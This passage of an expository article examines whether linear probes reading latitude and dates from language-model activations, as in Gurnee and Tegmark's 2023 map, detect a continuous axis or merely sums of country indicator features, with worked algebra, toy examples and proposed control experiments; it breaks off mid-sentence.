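# Continuous axes or sums of yes/no features: what a linear probe for latitude really finds in a language model

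## Features, linear probes and the map found in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing, without being trained on maps. Yet a researcher can record the numbers inside the model while it processes the name "Marseille" and estimate the city's latitude from a weighted sum of them. The same method can estimate the year in which a historical figure died. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used it in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* to draw a recognisable map of the world, and concluded that language models learn "literal world models".

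People disagree about what the weighted sum detects. The model may contain a continuous axis, a single direction along which its internal state moves in proportion to latitude. Or it may contain only yes/no facts, such as "is in France" and "is in Norway", which the researcher's weights convert into degrees. The map alone does not show which of these the model contains.

### Activations and features

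A model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates the input tokens' vectors one layer at a time, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. Researchers call this changing sequence of vectors the residual stream, and a token's vector at a given layer is its activation. An activation has the same number of entries at every layer. For Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 entries for the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

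A single entry in such a vector rarely means anything by itself. The usual working assumption is that meaning lies in directions. On the account that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give, an activation $h$ is a weighted sum

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

in which each $w_i$ is the direction belonging to one feature, and $x_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. For "Marseille" the list might include being a city, being a port and being in France. "Is in France" is an indicator feature: its $x$ is 1 for places in France and 0 for everywhere else.

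But $x$ doesn't have to be zero or one. It could also be 43.3, the latitude of Marseille in degrees, and $w$ would then be a continuous axis pointing "north". Both arrangements count as linear, which causes most of the confusion between them.

How does one get a feature's value back out? The simplest way is to take the inner product of the activation with some fixed vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that two claims often run together here. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation returns $x_i$, up to a small error. Writing out that inner product shows where the error comes from:

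$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = x_i\langle b_i, w_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j \langle b_i, w_j\rangle .$$

The researcher wants the first term. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which affects the reading to the extent that its direction overlaps with the probe vector.

### Why so many directions fit

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their overlap. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, or orthogonal. A space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, which seems like a tight limit for a model that has to represent every person, place and grammatical construction in its training data.

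A space of $n$ dimensions can hold far more than $n$ directions if small overlaps are allowed. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or roughly 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest Llama-2 model, so they are nearly orthogonal by chance. Deliberate placement can improve on this. Luisto placed 8,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions with no cosine larger than 0.0525. Elhage and colleagues note that, in principle, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. They call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition.

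Overlaps between feature directions cause interference, which stays low only while few features are active at once. If ten other features are on, each with strength 1, their overlaps in Luisto's arrangement could at worst add up to 0.525, about half the size of the signal. The total is usually much smaller because positive and negative overlaps cancel. For ten random directions in 2,048 dimensions, it is typically about 0.07. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at any time, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to read every one of them linearly. For fixed $k$, doubling the dimensions therefore squares the number of features that fit. They also proved that linear reading cannot work with far fewer dimensions, whereas a nonlinear decoder needs only about $k\log(m/k)$.

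Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured cosines between the input vectors of tokens in dozens of open models and found two classes of model. In one class, the cosines between unrelated tokens mostly stay below 0.1. In the other, the average cosine typically lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so unrelated tokens point in broadly similar directions. Token vectors are not features, and Guha treats extending the findings to features as a hypothesis. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers some support. It reports strong superposition in four families of open language models, with the squared overlaps between packed vectors shrinking in inverse proportion to the dimension.

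Countries need few dimensions by comparison. There are about 250 countries and territories, so a model with 4,096 dimensions could give each one an exactly perpendicular direction and have more than nine tenths of its dimensions left. Near-orthogonality still matters because the same space has to hold everything else the model represents. A probe can also work when the country directions aren't perpendicular to each other. According to the analysis by Garg and colleagues, it is enough for the probe vector for one feature to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, and those directions may overlap.

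### The ridge probe and its scores

A researcher rarely knows a feature's direction in advance, so the probe vector has to come from data. A linear probe is a regression that researchers fit to predict a labelled quantity from activations. It is their instrument and no part of the model. The standard version is ridge regression. Stack the activations of $n$ names into a matrix $A$, with one row per name and one column per entry of the activation, and put the true answers (latitude and longitude, or a year) into $Y$. The probe is the table of weights

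$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights by an amount that $\lambda$ sets. Without the second penalty, a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in its training names and then predict poorly on new ones. The predicted latitude of a new place is its activation multiplied by the latitude column of $\hat{W}$.

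The probe's column of weights for latitude has one number for each number in the activation, so it is a direction in activation space. Those weights come from a regression on coordinates that the researchers supplied. The regression can therefore use geographic information in the coordinates, such as where France lies relative to Norway, whether or not the model represents that information, so the direction may not be the model's own latitude direction.

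Three scores recur in this literature. $R^2$ is the fraction of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for on names outside the training set. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Spearman rank correlation compares only orderings, so a probe that ranks places perfectly from south to north scores 1 even if its predicted latitudes are far off. Proximity error is the share of all predictions that fall closer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place does. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. Gurnee and Tegmark introduced this score because the same error in kilometres matters more in some places than in others. An error of 500 km is serious on the East Coast of the United States but hardly matters in Siberia.

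### The map of 2023

Earlier work on geography in language models had unimpressive results. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) fitted probes to 3,527 cities using the models of the day, including BERT and GPT-2. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is good enough to get the continent roughly right. The newer models did not clearly beat Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector. Liétard and colleagues also found that cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries, in every model they tried.

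Gurnee and Tegmark used far larger models and about ten times as many labelled names. They built six datasets, three of places and three of dates. The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include towns, lakes and buildings whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures are the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The other four sets cover places in the United States; points of interest in New York City; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

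Gurnee and Tegmark ran each entry's bare name through a Llama-2 model and saved the activation at the name's last token, at every layer. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole name. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province at the end, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", and a probe on the last token would in effect have been reading the word "Iowa". They reordered such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County", so the model can still use the state, but the probe is no longer applied to the state's own token.

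They then fitted a separate ridge probe for each model, dataset and layer. The scores below are $R^2$ on held-out names, at a layer 60% of the way through the model. The last column gives the scores of a nonlinear probe on the largest model.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b | 70b, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
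| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The probe on the largest model explains 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places that were not in its training data, and 83.5% of the variance in years of death. Larger models do better on every dataset. Results are weakest on the New York dataset, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the obscurity of most of its entries. Accuracy rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off.

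Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference to the probe's performance, which suggests that the model retrieves these facts about a name whether or not they are requested. Putting ten random tokens before the name hurt performance substantially. Writing the name in capitals also hurt performance, but less.

The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. If the activations had encoded latitude nonlinearly, this probe should have clearly outperformed the linear one. Across all three models and six datasets, its largest gain over the linear probe was 0.02, and it did worse on several datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly or, more cautiously, that the information is at least linearly decodable. The cautious claim is safer. A set of indicator features is just as linear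 as a continuous axis, so the comparison can't show which of the two the model contains.

The measurements themselves have held up well. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world experiment on many smaller models, including the Pythia family, whose training text is public. They could read some geography out of even the smallest, and accuracy rose steadily with size. Because longer activation vectors give a probe more weights, they also tried lengthening the vectors of small models by duplication, but this did not help. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, got an $R^2$ of 0.87 for places and 0.78 for years of death from Llama-2-7b, within 0.01 of the published figures, and 0.74 and 0.70 from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Newer models behave similarly. *When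 Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude in Qwen3-1.7B, which has a quarter of the parameters of the smallest Llama-2.

The spelling of a town's name can hint at its region, as the endings "-grad" and "-ville" do, even to a reader who has never heard of the town. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that spelling alone accounts for half to two thirds of the probes' raw $R^2$ for world and US places. The Llama-2 probes still recover 63 to 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained, so the models contribute a good deal of information about the places themselves.

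### The authors' own doubt

The kind of information is still an open question, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves in the introduction to their paper. They wrote that the model may have learned only which country each place belongs to. They expected a language model to have a yes/no feature for membership of each country, with these features almost orthogonal to one another. A probe could then read latitude accurately by weighting each feature by its country's latitude. In that case, they wrote, "it is only the probe which learns the geometry of the different countries". The same argument applies to time, with centuries in place of countries.

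They tried to settle the question by testing probes on countries left out of the training data, but conceded that the results did not fully rule out the explanation. Barenholtz was still arguing for a version of it in 2026. On this account, the model may only label each place with its country, and the map may come from the coordinates the researchers used to train the probe.

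## How a weighted sum of country features can read out latitude

The doubt about the 2023 map comes down to a few lines of algebra. Suppose a model has one direction for each country and no direction for latitude. Write $u_c$ for the direction of country $c$, a vector of length 1, and suppose for now that all the country directions are exactly perpendicular. The activation for a place in country $c$ is

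$$h = u_c + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects everything else that the model represents about the place. A researcher who knows where the countries are can build a probe by adding up the country directions, each multiplied by its country's mean latitude:

$$w = \sum_{c} \mathrm{lat}_{c}\, u_{c}.$$

The probe's reading for a place is the inner product of $w$ with the activation:

$$\langle w, h\rangle = \sum_{c'} \mathrm{lat}_{c'} \langle u_{c'}, u_c\rangle + \langle w,\varepsilon\rangle = \mathrm{lat}_c + \langle w, \varepsilon\rangle .$$

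Perpendicular directions have an inner product of zero, so every other country adds nothing to the sum. The direction for the place's own country has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the reading is that country's mean latitude, apart from the $\varepsilon$ term.

### Eight cities in four countries

Kenya, Egypt, France and Norway have their centres near latitudes 0°, 27°, 46° and 65°. In a toy model whose activations have only four entries, Kenya could be (1, 0, 0, 0), Egypt (0, 1, 0, 0), France (0, 0, 1, 0) and Norway (0, 0, 0, 1). The probe is then the list (0, 27, 46, 65). With $\varepsilon$ set to zero, it gives these readings for two cities in each country:

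| City | Country | True latitude | Reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mombasa | Kenya | −4.0° | 0° | +4.0° |
| Mandera | Kenya | 3.9° | 0° | −3.9° |
| Aswan | Egypt | 24.1° | 27° | +2.9° |
| Cairo | Egypt | 30.0° | 27° | −3.0° |
| Marseille | France | 43.3° | 46° | +2.7° |
| Paris | France | 48.9° | 46° | −2.9° |
| Oslo | Norway | 59.9° | 65° | +5.1° |
| Tromsø | Norway | 69.6° | 65° | −4.6° |

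The weighted sum gives 65° for both Oslo and Tromsø, which are more than 1,000 km apart. The $R^2$ over the eight cities is still 0.976, higher than any score Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2.

In the toy example, the north-south order comes entirely from the list of weights (0, 27, 46, 65). The activations don't contain that order, because any two of the four country vectors are the same distance apart, $\sqrt{2}$, so Kenya is as far from Norway as it is from Egypt. A second list, (41, 32, 4, 15), applied to the same four features gives the mean longitude of each country's cities, and the two lists together give each country a position on a map. For years of death, the list would hold a number for each century, such as 1650 for the seventeenth and 1750 for the eighteenth.

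### Country directions that overlap

Exactly perpendicular directions are a convenience. Suppose instead that a model has 200 country directions pointing at random in 4,096 dimensions. Their cosines are typically about $1/64$, positive or negative, and the simple sum now picks up a little of every other country:

$$\langle w, u_c\rangle = \mathrm{lat}_c + \sum_{c'\neq c} \mathrm{lat}_{c'} \langle u_{c'}, u_c\rangle .$$

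If a typical latitude is 30° in size, each of the 199 unwanted terms is about $30/64$, or 0.47°. They could in principle add up to 93°. But their signs are random and most of them cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\frac{30 \times \sqrt{199}}{64} \approx 6.6°.$$

That is about 730 km. The error depends only on the country, so it shifts every place in France by the same amount in the same direction.

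A regression can remove this error completely, because its weights don't have to equal the latitudes. Put the country directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$. The probe reads every country correctly if $U^\top w = \mathrm{lat}$, where $\mathrm{lat}$ is the list of mean latitudes, and the shortest vector that satisfies this is

$$w = U (U^\top U)^{-1} \mathrm{lat}.$$

The similarity matrix $U^\top U$ contains the inner product of every pair of country directions. It has an inverse whenever the directions are linearly independent, meaning that no country's direction is a weighted sum of the others. In 4,096 dimensions, 200 random directions are practically certain to be linearly independent.

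To see what the inverse does, suppose the directions for Egypt and France overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.5. The simple sum gives $27 + 0.5 \times 46 = 50°$ for Egypt and $46 + 0.5 \times 27 = 59.5°$ for France, both far from the true latitudes of 27° and 46°. The fitted weights are 5.33 for Egypt and 43.33 for France. These weights are not the countries' latitudes, but they give the correct readings of $5.33 + 0.5 \times 43.33 = 27°$ for Egypt and $43.33 + 0.5 \times 5.33 = 46°$ for France.

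So the argument works as long as the country directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as countries. Gurnee and Tegmark stated it for nearly orthogonal directions, but near-orthogonality isn't necessary.

### Noise, uncertainty and the ridge penalty

The term $\langle w, \varepsilon\rangle$ is harder to remove, because it differs from place to place. Its size depends on the length of the probe vector $w$. With 200 perpendicular country directions and typical latitudes of 30°, that length is $30\sqrt{200} \approx 424$. If $\varepsilon$ is as long as the country vector and points in a random direction, its cosine with $w$ is about $1/64$, and it shifts the reading by $424/64 \approx 6.6°$. For random country directions, correcting the overlaps removes the whole interference error but makes $w$ about 2.5% longer, which increases the shift from $\varepsilon$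 only slightly, to about 6.8°.

A probe that read only country features would put all the places in a country at the same point, but the published maps show clouds of points. Random noise of six or seven degrees would spread each country's places into a cloud that overlaps its neighbours.

Uncertainty about the country would also produce intermediate predictions. Suppose a model's activation for an obscure town contains 0.7 of the Egypt feature and 0.3 of the France feature. The probe outputs $0.7 \times 27 + 0.3 \times 46 = 32.7°$, a latitude in the Mediterranean, although the activation contains no information about anything between Egypt and France. A smooth spread of predictions is therefore weak evidence for a continuous axis.

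Ridge regression changes the weights in another way, by penalising long probe vectors. When the directions are perpendicular and there is no noise, the fitted weight for country $c$ is

$$a_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + \lambda}\,\mathrm{lat}_c ,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training places in the country and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Take $\lambda = 10$. If the training set has 190 Norwegian places, Norway reads 61.8° instead of 65°. If it has only 10, Norway reads 32.5°. The penalty pulls poorly sampled countries towards the equator or, if the regression also fits a constant term as Barenholtz did, towards the average latitude of the dataset.

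Noise also shrinks the weights, even without a penalty. With a noise vector as long as the country vector and unlimited training data, the best weights for 200 equally common countries are about 5% smaller than the latitudes, so the probe gives 62° for Norway. The smaller weights add a small, systematic error, but they also make the probe vector shorter, so it picks up less noise. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a probe predicts each training item after being fitted to all the others. A penalty that makes the readings much worse will therefore not be selected if a weaker one gives better predictions.

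### The highest score a sum can reach

A probe that knows only the country has to give every place in that country the same latitude. The mean is the choice that makes the squared error smallest, so the error that remains is the spread of places around their own country's mean. The total variance of latitude splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{lat}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{lat}_c)}_{\text{between countries}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{lat}\mid c)\big]}_{\text{within countries}} .$$

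The best possible $R^2$ for a sum of country features is then the between-group share:

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{lat}\mid c)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{lat})} = \eta^2 .$$

*How High Is 0.6?* generalizes the same formula to give the best score that any restricted set of information allows. It argues that a probe score at or below that level does not by itself establish that the activations contain anything about the target beyond that information. The paper applied this to spelling. The level is far higher for countries. Barenholtz measured an $\eta^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude in the world dataset.

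A pure sum of country features could score higher than 0.911, the best linear-probe score for Llama-2. A plausible amount of noise would account for the difference. In the eight-city example, a random error of 6.6° per place would lower the $R^2$ from 0.976 to about 0.90.

### Why a nonlinear probe does no better

A sum of country features would also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe gained so little over the linear one. If the activation encodes only which country a place is in, the best prediction is that country's mean latitude. A linear probe already returns that mean when the country directions are linearly independent, so a neural network can't predict latitude any better.

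The comparison does exclude some codes. For example, a model could represent 200 countries in only 20 dimensions. A neural network might still tell the countries apart, but a linear probe could not give each one its own latitude.

A linear probe can also recover coordinates from a network that was never trained to represent them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, scattered points over a square and passed each point's two coordinates through a fixed set of random cosine functions, then through an untrained neural network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's output recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units. The transformed points lay on a curved surface, and the probe used only the directions in which that surface happened to look flat.

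They suggest also running the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the coordinates and measuring how much of the activations' variance this explains. On this reverse test, the random network scored about 0.2 and a network trained to report the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.99, although the two had scored almost the same on the forward probe.

With 200 equally common, perpendicular country vectors, latitude explains only $1/199$ of the variance among them, so the reverse score would be 0.5%. An activation that contained only a latitude axis would score 100%. But a language model's activations also contain thousands of features unrelated to latitude, so a latitude axis would get a low score too. Kutluozen and colleagues use the reverse score to test for a "linear world model", in which the chosen variables must dominate the activations. A model could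 have a latitude axis without meeting that condition.

### New places from familiar countries

Gurnee and Tegmark held out roughly a fifth of the world places at random. The probe's scores on those places show that it has not simply memorised a coordinate for each name, but they don't show whether it reads latitude from a weighted sum of country features.

A Norwegian village may appear only in the test set, but its name may have appeared many times in the language model's own training text, and the model may have linked it to Norway. If so, the village's activation contains $u_{\text{Norway}}$, and the probe outputs 65°. The probe only needs to have been trained on other Norwegian places. Barenholtz's test set covers 273 countries and territories, so the remaining 32,000 or so places provide more than 100 training examples per country on average.

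The held-out score therefore tests whether the language model encodes which country a place name belongs to, using names the probe was not trained on. The probe learned each country's coordinates from other places in that country, so the score does not test those coordinates. Testing them requires leaving out entire countries.

### Scrambling the countries

The formula $w = U (U^\top U)^{-1} \mathrm{lat}$ works for any numbers assigned to the countries, not just latitudes. If we replace each latitude with the country's position in the alphabet, the number of letters in its name or a random number, the formula gives a probe that reads the new score exactly. A model that contains only country features therefore represents latitude no more than it represents alphabetical order.

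This suggests a control experiment. Shuffle the mean coordinates among the countries, so that France might sit where Bolivia is and Norway where Ghana is. Move every place along with its country and keep its offset from the country's centre. Then fit a new probe to the false coordinates and test it on new places from the same countries. The score depends on what the model contains and on how the researcher shuffles:

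| Coordinates given to the probe | Expected $R^2$ if the model has only country features | Expected $R^2$ if the model has only a latitude axis and a longitude axis |
|---|---|---|
| True coordinates | about 0.96 | about 1 |
| Shuffled among all places | about 0 | about 0 |
| Shuffled among countries | about 0.96 | about 0.01 |

The figures don't account for noise or the ridge penalty. The 0.01 is expected by chance, because two axes fitted to random scores for 200 countries explain $2/199$ of the variance on average.

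Only shuffling latitudes among countries distinguishes a sum of country features from a continuous latitude axis. Shuffling them among all places gives Oslo and Tromsø, both in Norway, unrelated latitudes, which a sum of country features can't fit any better than an axis can.

A fair version of the shuffle would swap countries with similar numbers of places, repeat the swaps many times and choose $\lambda$ afresh each time. Countries contribute very different numbers of places, and Gurnee and Tegmark mention that the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country. Shuffling without matching these numbers could move the best-sampled countries to extreme latitudes and change the variance that the probe has to explain.

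A low scrambled score would be strong evidence against a sum of unrelated country features, since a probe could use such features to fit false coordinates as easily as true ones. A high score would be weaker evidence for such a sum, because it would show only that a probe can read the country from the activation, which nearly everyone expects, and a model with both country features and a latitude axis would also score high.

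An intermediate result is also possible, because neighbouring countries may have similar directions. Suppose Norway and Sweden have a cosine of 0.95. To read them at their true latitudes, 65° and 62°, the probe needs a vector of length 65. If the shuffle leaves Norway at 65° but moves Sweden to the equator, the probe has to magnify the small difference between the two directions, which takes a vector of length 208. This longer vector picks up more than three times as much noise, and the ridge penalty on it is larger. The probe would then score better on true coordinates than on scrambled ones, even without a latitude axis in the model. A gap between the two scores is evidence that the country directions have a map-like arrangement, which is more structure than an unstructured sum has but less than an axis.

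### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea of testing a probe on meaningless labels. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

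Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could learn almost any labelling of the words. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, reports that linear probes tend to be selective and nonlinear ones much less so.

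Scrambled country coordinates are a control task in this sense. Each country corresponds to a distinct word, and each town in it corresponds to one occurrence of that word. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do well only on words in its training data, apart from lucky guesses. Likewise, a probe can learn a false latitude for Norway only if its training data includes Norwegian places. A random split guarantees this for almost every country.

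The good record of linear probes on part-of-speech tagging does not show that a linear probe for latitude would be selective. A linear probe on ELMo activations, which have 1,024 entries, cannot fit an arbitrary tag for each of the tens of thousands of distinct words in the part-of-speech data, but a probe on activations with at least 4,096 entries can fit an arbitrary latitude for each of about 250 countries. If the activations held only country features, the selectivity of a linear probe for latitude would be close to zero.

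*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises one objection to control tasks. It points out that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which looks up each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. That makes a control task an odd comparison for a grammatical task, in which the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. It is an advantage for latitude, because a table of countries and their latitudes is exactly the explanation under test.

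*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn the random labels in a control task. The paper tested a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. By the usual measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the activations may be responsible for part of the control score.

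Hewitt and Liang's results support this. Their linear probe's control accuracy falls from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 65.2% on its second, while its real accuracy barely changes. The probe is the same in both cases, and they suggest that control accuracy falls because the word's identity is harder to recover from the second layer. A scrambled-country score would be worth having even if it only measured, in the same way, how easily a probe can recover the country from a given layer.

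How selective a probe appears can depend on whether researchers randomise labels by place or by country. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, describes a control task as one that gives random labels to inputs, and takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. If each place got a random label, a pure sum of country features would score about 0.96 on true latitudes and about 0 on the control, so it would look almost perfectly selective for latitude. If each country got a random label instead, the same activations would show no selectivity.

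### Who has run it

Nobody appears to have published the country-level scramble for geography. Liétard and colleagues ran a similar control in 2021, shuffling the coordinates of their 3,527 cities ten times and comparing the errors with those of probes trained on the real coordinates. For the linear probes, the error on real coordinates was 36 to 56% lower. But they shuffled cities individually, so French cities were no longer near each other, and a sum of country features would have beaten that control as easily as a true map.

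They also shuffled coordinates among 249 countries and territories, using one activation for each country's name. The test countries were absent from training, and no probe can guess the random coordinates of a country it has never seen, so the probe had to fail whatever the model contained. The missing experiment would shuffle coordinates among countries, train the probe on some places in each country, and test it on other places in the same countries.

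Barenholtz also used a shuffle, but for a different purpose. He assigned fixed word vectors to the wrong places and kept each country's true coordinates. He did this to check that removing the information the vectors share with a language model's activations matters only when the vectors match the places.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same logic to another subject. It fits probes to activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning, to predict which activations would help the model answer directly when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, like scrambling the countries. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, like shuffling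 latitudes among the towns of one country. All 50 main probes beat the within-position control, so they had picked up more than position.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tries every labelling instead of a random sample. It uses eight experimental conditions, which can form two groups of four in 35 ways, and fits a linear classifier to each grouping. If the eight conditions had linearly independent directions and little noise, a classifier trained on all of them could learn any of the 35 groupings, including the meaningless ones. The paper therefore also trains on three conditions from each group and tests on the remaining two. If the eight directions were unrelated, the classifier would do no better than chance on that test.

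## The possible internal codes and what each predicts

A latitude axis and a set of unrelated country features are only two of the codes a model could use. A code, in this sense, is a rule that gives each place $x$ a vector $v(x)$, which the activation contains along with everything else the model represents about the place. What a linear probe can do with a code depends on its similarity matrix, taken here over places instead of countries:

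$$K_{ij} = \langle v_i, v_j\rangle .$$

Noise aside, the ridge prediction for a new place is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \,\langle v(x), v_i\rangle, \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y ,$$

where the sum runs over the training places and $y$ lists their latitudes. The vectors enter only through their inner products. Rotating all of them together would leave every prediction unchanged, so a probe can't reveal which individual directions are the model's own features. That takes feature dictionaries or interventions. But different similarity matrices do lead to different errors on places unlike those in the training set, and those errors are measurable.

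With a very small $\lambda$, the regression gives the shortest weight vector that fits the training places exactly. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes the result as the smoothest function that passes through the data. The similarity matrix determines what counts as smooth, and therefore the probe's predictions for places outside the training set.

### A single axis

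The simplest code stores latitude as a distance along one direction $u$ of length 1:

$$v(x) = x\,u, \qquad K(x,x') = x\,x' .$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of every other row, so the matrix has rank one. The distance between two vectors equals the difference in latitude, but a larger inner product doesn't mean that two countries are closer in latitude. France, at 46°, has an inner product of 2,116 with itself and 2,990 with Norway, at 65°.

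Without noise, a single training place away from the equator is enough to fit the probe. The probe then gives the correct latitude for every other place, even in countries, continents or latitude ranges missing from the training data.

### Unrelated indicators

The pure country code of the previous section gives each country its own perpendicular direction:

$$v(x) = u_{c(x)}, \qquad K(x,x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{same country}\\ 0 & \text{different countries.}\end{cases}$$

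With one place per country, $K$ is the identity matrix. If a researcher leaves Norway and Kenya out of the training set, every inner product between a place in either country and a training place is zero. The probe then outputs the same number for both countries, which is zero or, if the regression fits a constant term, a typical latitude for the training data.

There is some reason to expect a code like this. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts earlier findings that networks trained to sort inputs into categories place the categories at the corners of a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. Later work treated next-token prediction as a kind of classification and found an analogous structure in language models.

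### Nested indicators and the hierarchical mesh

Countries belong to continents and contain regions and cities. A model might have an indicator feature at each level:

$$v(x) = a\,u_{\text{continent}} + b\,u_{\text{country}} + c\,u_{\text{region}} + d\,u_{\text{city}} .$$

If all the directions are perpendicular, the similarity of two places is $a^2$ if they share a continent, plus $b^2$ if they share a country, and so on. When the places are sorted by geography, the similarity matrix consists of blocks within blocks. Strasbourg would be more similar to Brest, at the other end of France, than to Kehl, which is just across the Rhine in Germany.

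This code gives a probe some information about countries it hasn't seen. Suppose $a = b = 1$, each country contributes one vector, and the regression has no constant term. A probe trained on $m$ other countries in the continent then outputs

$$\frac{m}{m+1} \times (\text{their mean latitude})$$

for the missing one. With nine European countries averaging 50°, it puts Norway at 45°. Norway lands in Europe, but Portugal would land in the same place.

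Languages seem to follow a nested arrangement. In three open models, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, with each shape roughly perpendicular to the direction for their family, such as Germanic. The paper also found that more closely related languages are nearer to each other, which equal indicators would not produce.

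*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studied hierarchies such as organism, animal, bird. It compared the similarity matrices of 15-word trees with a theoretical matrix in which similarity falls with distance on the tree. The theory predicts the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in decreasing order of variance. The first component should be roughly constant, the next should separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, matched the prediction much better than versions with shuffled labels did.

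Their theoretical matrix comes only from how often words appear together in text. It also approximately reproduces the right angles that earlier researchers found between a general concept's vector and the part a more specific concept adds to it. A block-shaped similarity matrix is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate yes/no feature for each category.

Gurnee and Tegmark, too, allowed that the model's yes/no features might form a hierarchy, with boundaries that don't follow those of countries or decades. At the end of the paper they conjectured, without testing it, that the model's own structure is "a discretized hierarchical mesh", in which each place is a "linear combination of its nearest basis points at each level of granularity". They expected larger models to have more basis points and finer levels, down to neighbourhoods within cities.

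The mesh differs from nested indicators if the combinations are graded. Take one level of the mesh, with basis points at 40° and 50°. Marseille, at 43.3°, would be 0.67 of the first and 0.33 of the second, and a probe with weights of 40 and 50 would read

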